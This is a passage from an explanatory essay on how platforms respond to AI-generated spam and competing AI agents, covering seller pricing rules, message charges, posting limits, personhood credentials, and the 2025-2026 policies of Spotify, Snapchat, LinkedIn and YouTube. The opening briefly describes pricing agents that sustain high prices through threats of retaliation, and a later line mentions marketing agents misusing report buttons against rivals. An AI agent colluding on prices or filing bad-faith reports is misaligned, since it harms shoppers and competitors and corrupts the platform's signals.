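Agents that react within a day are more than patient enough for the threat of retaliation to matter, so it could still keep prices high. A shop can weaken the threat by protecting the seller that cuts first. Suppose it promises A the top place at a price of $45 unless B undercuts by at least $25. A then earns $2,500 every day, and B would have to sell at cost to take the place back. This gives each seller a reason to cut first.

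Johnson and colleagues tested their rules in simulations with Q-learners and found that a platform could lower prices and increase its own profit, but that it might need rules that consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Under such rules, however, shoppers see fewer products, and a seller that keeps losing the top place may leave. Sellers could also cut the listed price and make up the difference with delivery charges or cheaper parts, so the platform would have to compare the full price of similar products.

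### Charging for messages

A platform can also charge for each post. In the posting contest between two agents, the cheap tool cut the cost of a post to 10 cents. If the platform charged another 90 cents, a post would cost $1 again and the agents would go back from 500 posts a day to 50. They would still spend $50 in total, but only $5 of that would be the cost of making posts. The other $45 would go to the platform instead of being wasted, and each agent would still earn $25.

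Simon Anderson and André de Palma developed the theory of this problem in *Information Congestion* (2009). When people can open only some of their messages, each message makes the others less likely to be opened, and its sender has no reason to care. A higher cost of sending discourages the senders with the least to gain. If the average message improves as a result, people may also open more messages.

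Suppose a reader opens 20 messages a day, chosen at random. Of 100 possible senders, the first would earn 1 cent if the reader opened its message, the second 2 cents, and so on up to $1.

| Charge per message | Messages sent | Value of opened messages to senders | Paid to platform | Left for senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $10.10 | $0 | $10.10 |
| 20 cents | 50 | $15.10 | $10.00 | $5.10 |

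The charge creates $5 of extra value, but the platform collects $10, so the senders as a group lose half of what they had. Whether the reader benefits depends on which senders drop out. A scammer may earn more from a message than a local charity, in which case the charge would drive out the charity before the scammer.

A platform could protect small senders by letting everyone send a few messages a day for free, though this encourages senders to open more accounts. It could also take a deposit for each message and return it unless the recipient marks the message as unwanted, but some recipients might do that just to punish the sender.

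### Bringing back friction

Effort used to act as an informal filter by discouraging casual messages. A personal letter took time to write, so it showed that the sender was serious. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 kinds of interaction where this filter is failing, including job applications, product reviews, grant proposals and public comments on regulations.

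Some of the best evidence on the list comes from a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 51%. But the correlation between tailoring a letter to the job and getting a callback fell by 51%, and employers relied more on applicants' work history.

A platform can restore friction without charging money by limiting how many applications or posts each account can make. If freelancers could apply for only ten jobs a week, an application would again show real interest, however little time it took to write. A limit treats people with little money more fairly than a fee would, but it is harder on newcomers, who need more attempts to get a first job. It also fails if one person can open many accounts.

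### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Reliability scores, free allowances and posting limits all depend on stopping people from opening unlimited accounts. One way to do this is proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a real person who has not already used up their share of accounts.

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for a platform to limit each person to one account without learning their name. An issuer, such as a government, checks someone once and gives them a digital credential. When they join a platform, their device uses it to produce a code that is always the same for that person on that platform. A second account would produce the same code, so the platform could refuse it. Each platform would receive a different code, so platforms could not combine their records to track the person.

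On Moltbook, about 17,000 owners had 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. A limit of ten per owner would have cut the total to 170,000 at most. The platform still could not have told whether a person or an agent wrote a post, because a person with a valid credential can let an agent do all the writing. Spammers could also rent credentials from people who need the money, though they would at least have to pay for each extra account.

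The initial check creates its own privacy risk. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered World, a project that scans people's irises to prove that they are unique, to stop collecting data in the country. Using government documents avoids iris scans, but it excludes people without them and may deter those who have reason to fear their government. Even with a good design, people have to trust that the issuer and the platforms are not secretly linking their accounts.

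Spotify introduced a "Verified by Spotify" badge in 2026 to show that a real person is behind an artist profile. The hundreds of thousands of profiles it has verified cover more than 99% of the artists listeners actively search for. Catalini and colleagues expect proof of origin to become more valuable as AI makes content cheaper to produce. But a new musician without a badge may find it even harder to get noticed.

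### What platforms did in 2025 and 2026

Platforms mostly relied on removing content, recommending it less or refusing to pay for it. They published far more about what they removed than about what happened afterwards.

#### Spotify, Snapchat and LinkedIn

In September 2025, Spotify announced that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in 12 months. It also promised a filter that would identify uploaders who used tricks such as mass uploads and very short tracks, and stop recommending their music. In August 2026, it said that it would label artists whose public identity appeared to be AI-generated and, by default, leave them out of its recommendations. The label depends on the artist's identity, not on how the music was made, so a real person can upload AI tracks under their own name without being labeled.

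Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed, in July 2026. Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* reports that the number of people contributing to the feed had more than doubled in a year, but that growth came before the change, so it isn't evidence that the rule works. Snap also admits that no detection system is perfect.

LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" button at the end of July, 404 Media reported. LinkedIn announced that views of posts it classed as slop had fallen by 40%, which is one of the few published measures of an effect. But the figure depends on LinkedIn's own classification, so it excludes slop that its detector misses. Competitors could also use the button against each other, as the marketing agents did with their reports. To prevent this, LinkedIn would need to track how reliable each user's reports are.

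#### YouTube

In July 2025, YouTube clarified that its rule against paying for repetitive videos also covers mass-produced ones. Six months later, it terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). Constantin also reports that people who make their own videos but never appear on camera complain that YouTube's algorithm now favours videos with a visible host.

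The removals did not end the problem. In March 2026, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* described a network of more than two dozen channels that published near-identical political videos, some with invented events. In August, AI "news" channels were still drawing huge audiences with false stories about the collapse of Democratic-run states (Stan, *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*, 2026). In September, YouTube acted against another group of accounts, days after journalists had named them (Tani and Massara, *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*, 2026).

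Refusing to pay for such videos reduces the prize for making them without restricting the content itself. In the Tullock contest, halving the prize halves what agents spend on competing for it. But withholding payment only affects income that the platform controls. 404 Media describes a supplement company, Rosabella, that used AI content to sell its products through TikTok. A company like that earns money from sales, so losing a share of advertising revenue would hardly matter to it.

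#### Removing whole networks

Removing channels one at a time is slow when an operator can quickly open new ones. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a system at Google that looks for groups of accounts instead. It first uses technical signals and posting patterns to find accounts that probably have the same operator. A language model then looks for signs of mass production, such as repetitive scripts and unusually fast uploads. If enough channels in a group show these signs, the system can terminate the group.

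Google's AI spam system terminated 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months, according to Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*. Outlook Respawn's *Google AI spam system terminated 130K channels in six months* reports that Google has not confirmed the platform was YouTube, despite the Fstoppers title.

In tests, 95% of the system's automatic decisions against AI-narrated stories were correct, and it caught 83% of the offending material. For sexual content, it was equally accurate but caught only 68%. Mathur and colleagues had no reliable results for the newest video generators. They also report that fewer than 1% of terminations were later overturned, but this is a weak measure of accuracy because people whose channels disappear may not appeal, or may appeal and lose.

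Spam operators can try to evade detection by making their accounts look less related, for example by using separate devices and uploading at different times. These extra steps make spam more expensive, so detection is useful even if it never catches all of it. But a media company that runs several honest channels may also look like a coordinated network.

### When the platform benefits from the problem

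Platforms have mixed motives for using these remedies. YouTube splits advertising revenue with the channels it pays, so a popular AI channel earns money for both YouTube and the channel's operator. In January 2026, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised both to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content and to release more AI tools for creators (Tubefilter, 2026). Google, which owns YouTube, also makes the video generator Veo. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the same contradiction across social media, where companies restrict AI content while encouraging people to make it.

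Snap's policy shows how a rule against AI content can also favour the platform's own products. Its guidelines, quoted in Engadget's *Snapchat is cracking down on AI slop in Spotlight*, demote wholly AI-generated content "created outside of Snapchat", but videos edited with Snapchat's AI tools can still appear in recommendations. Using the platform's own software does not make a video more useful to viewers.

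A platform has a reason to act if bad content drives people away. YouTube's head of trust and safety, Matt Halprin, said that emotionally manipulative videos put viewers off returning to a channel "or maybe even the platform", according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content*. But the loss may take time to appear. Suppose showing more AI videos immediately raises viewing by 2% but drives away an extra 0.5% of the audience every month. A two-week test would show a clear gain, but that gain would disappear after about four months.

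If viewers have nowhere else to go, the loss may never appear. People often stay on a platform because their friends, customers or favourite creators are there, even when the feed gets worse. The platform can then keep earning from content that its audience would rather not see.
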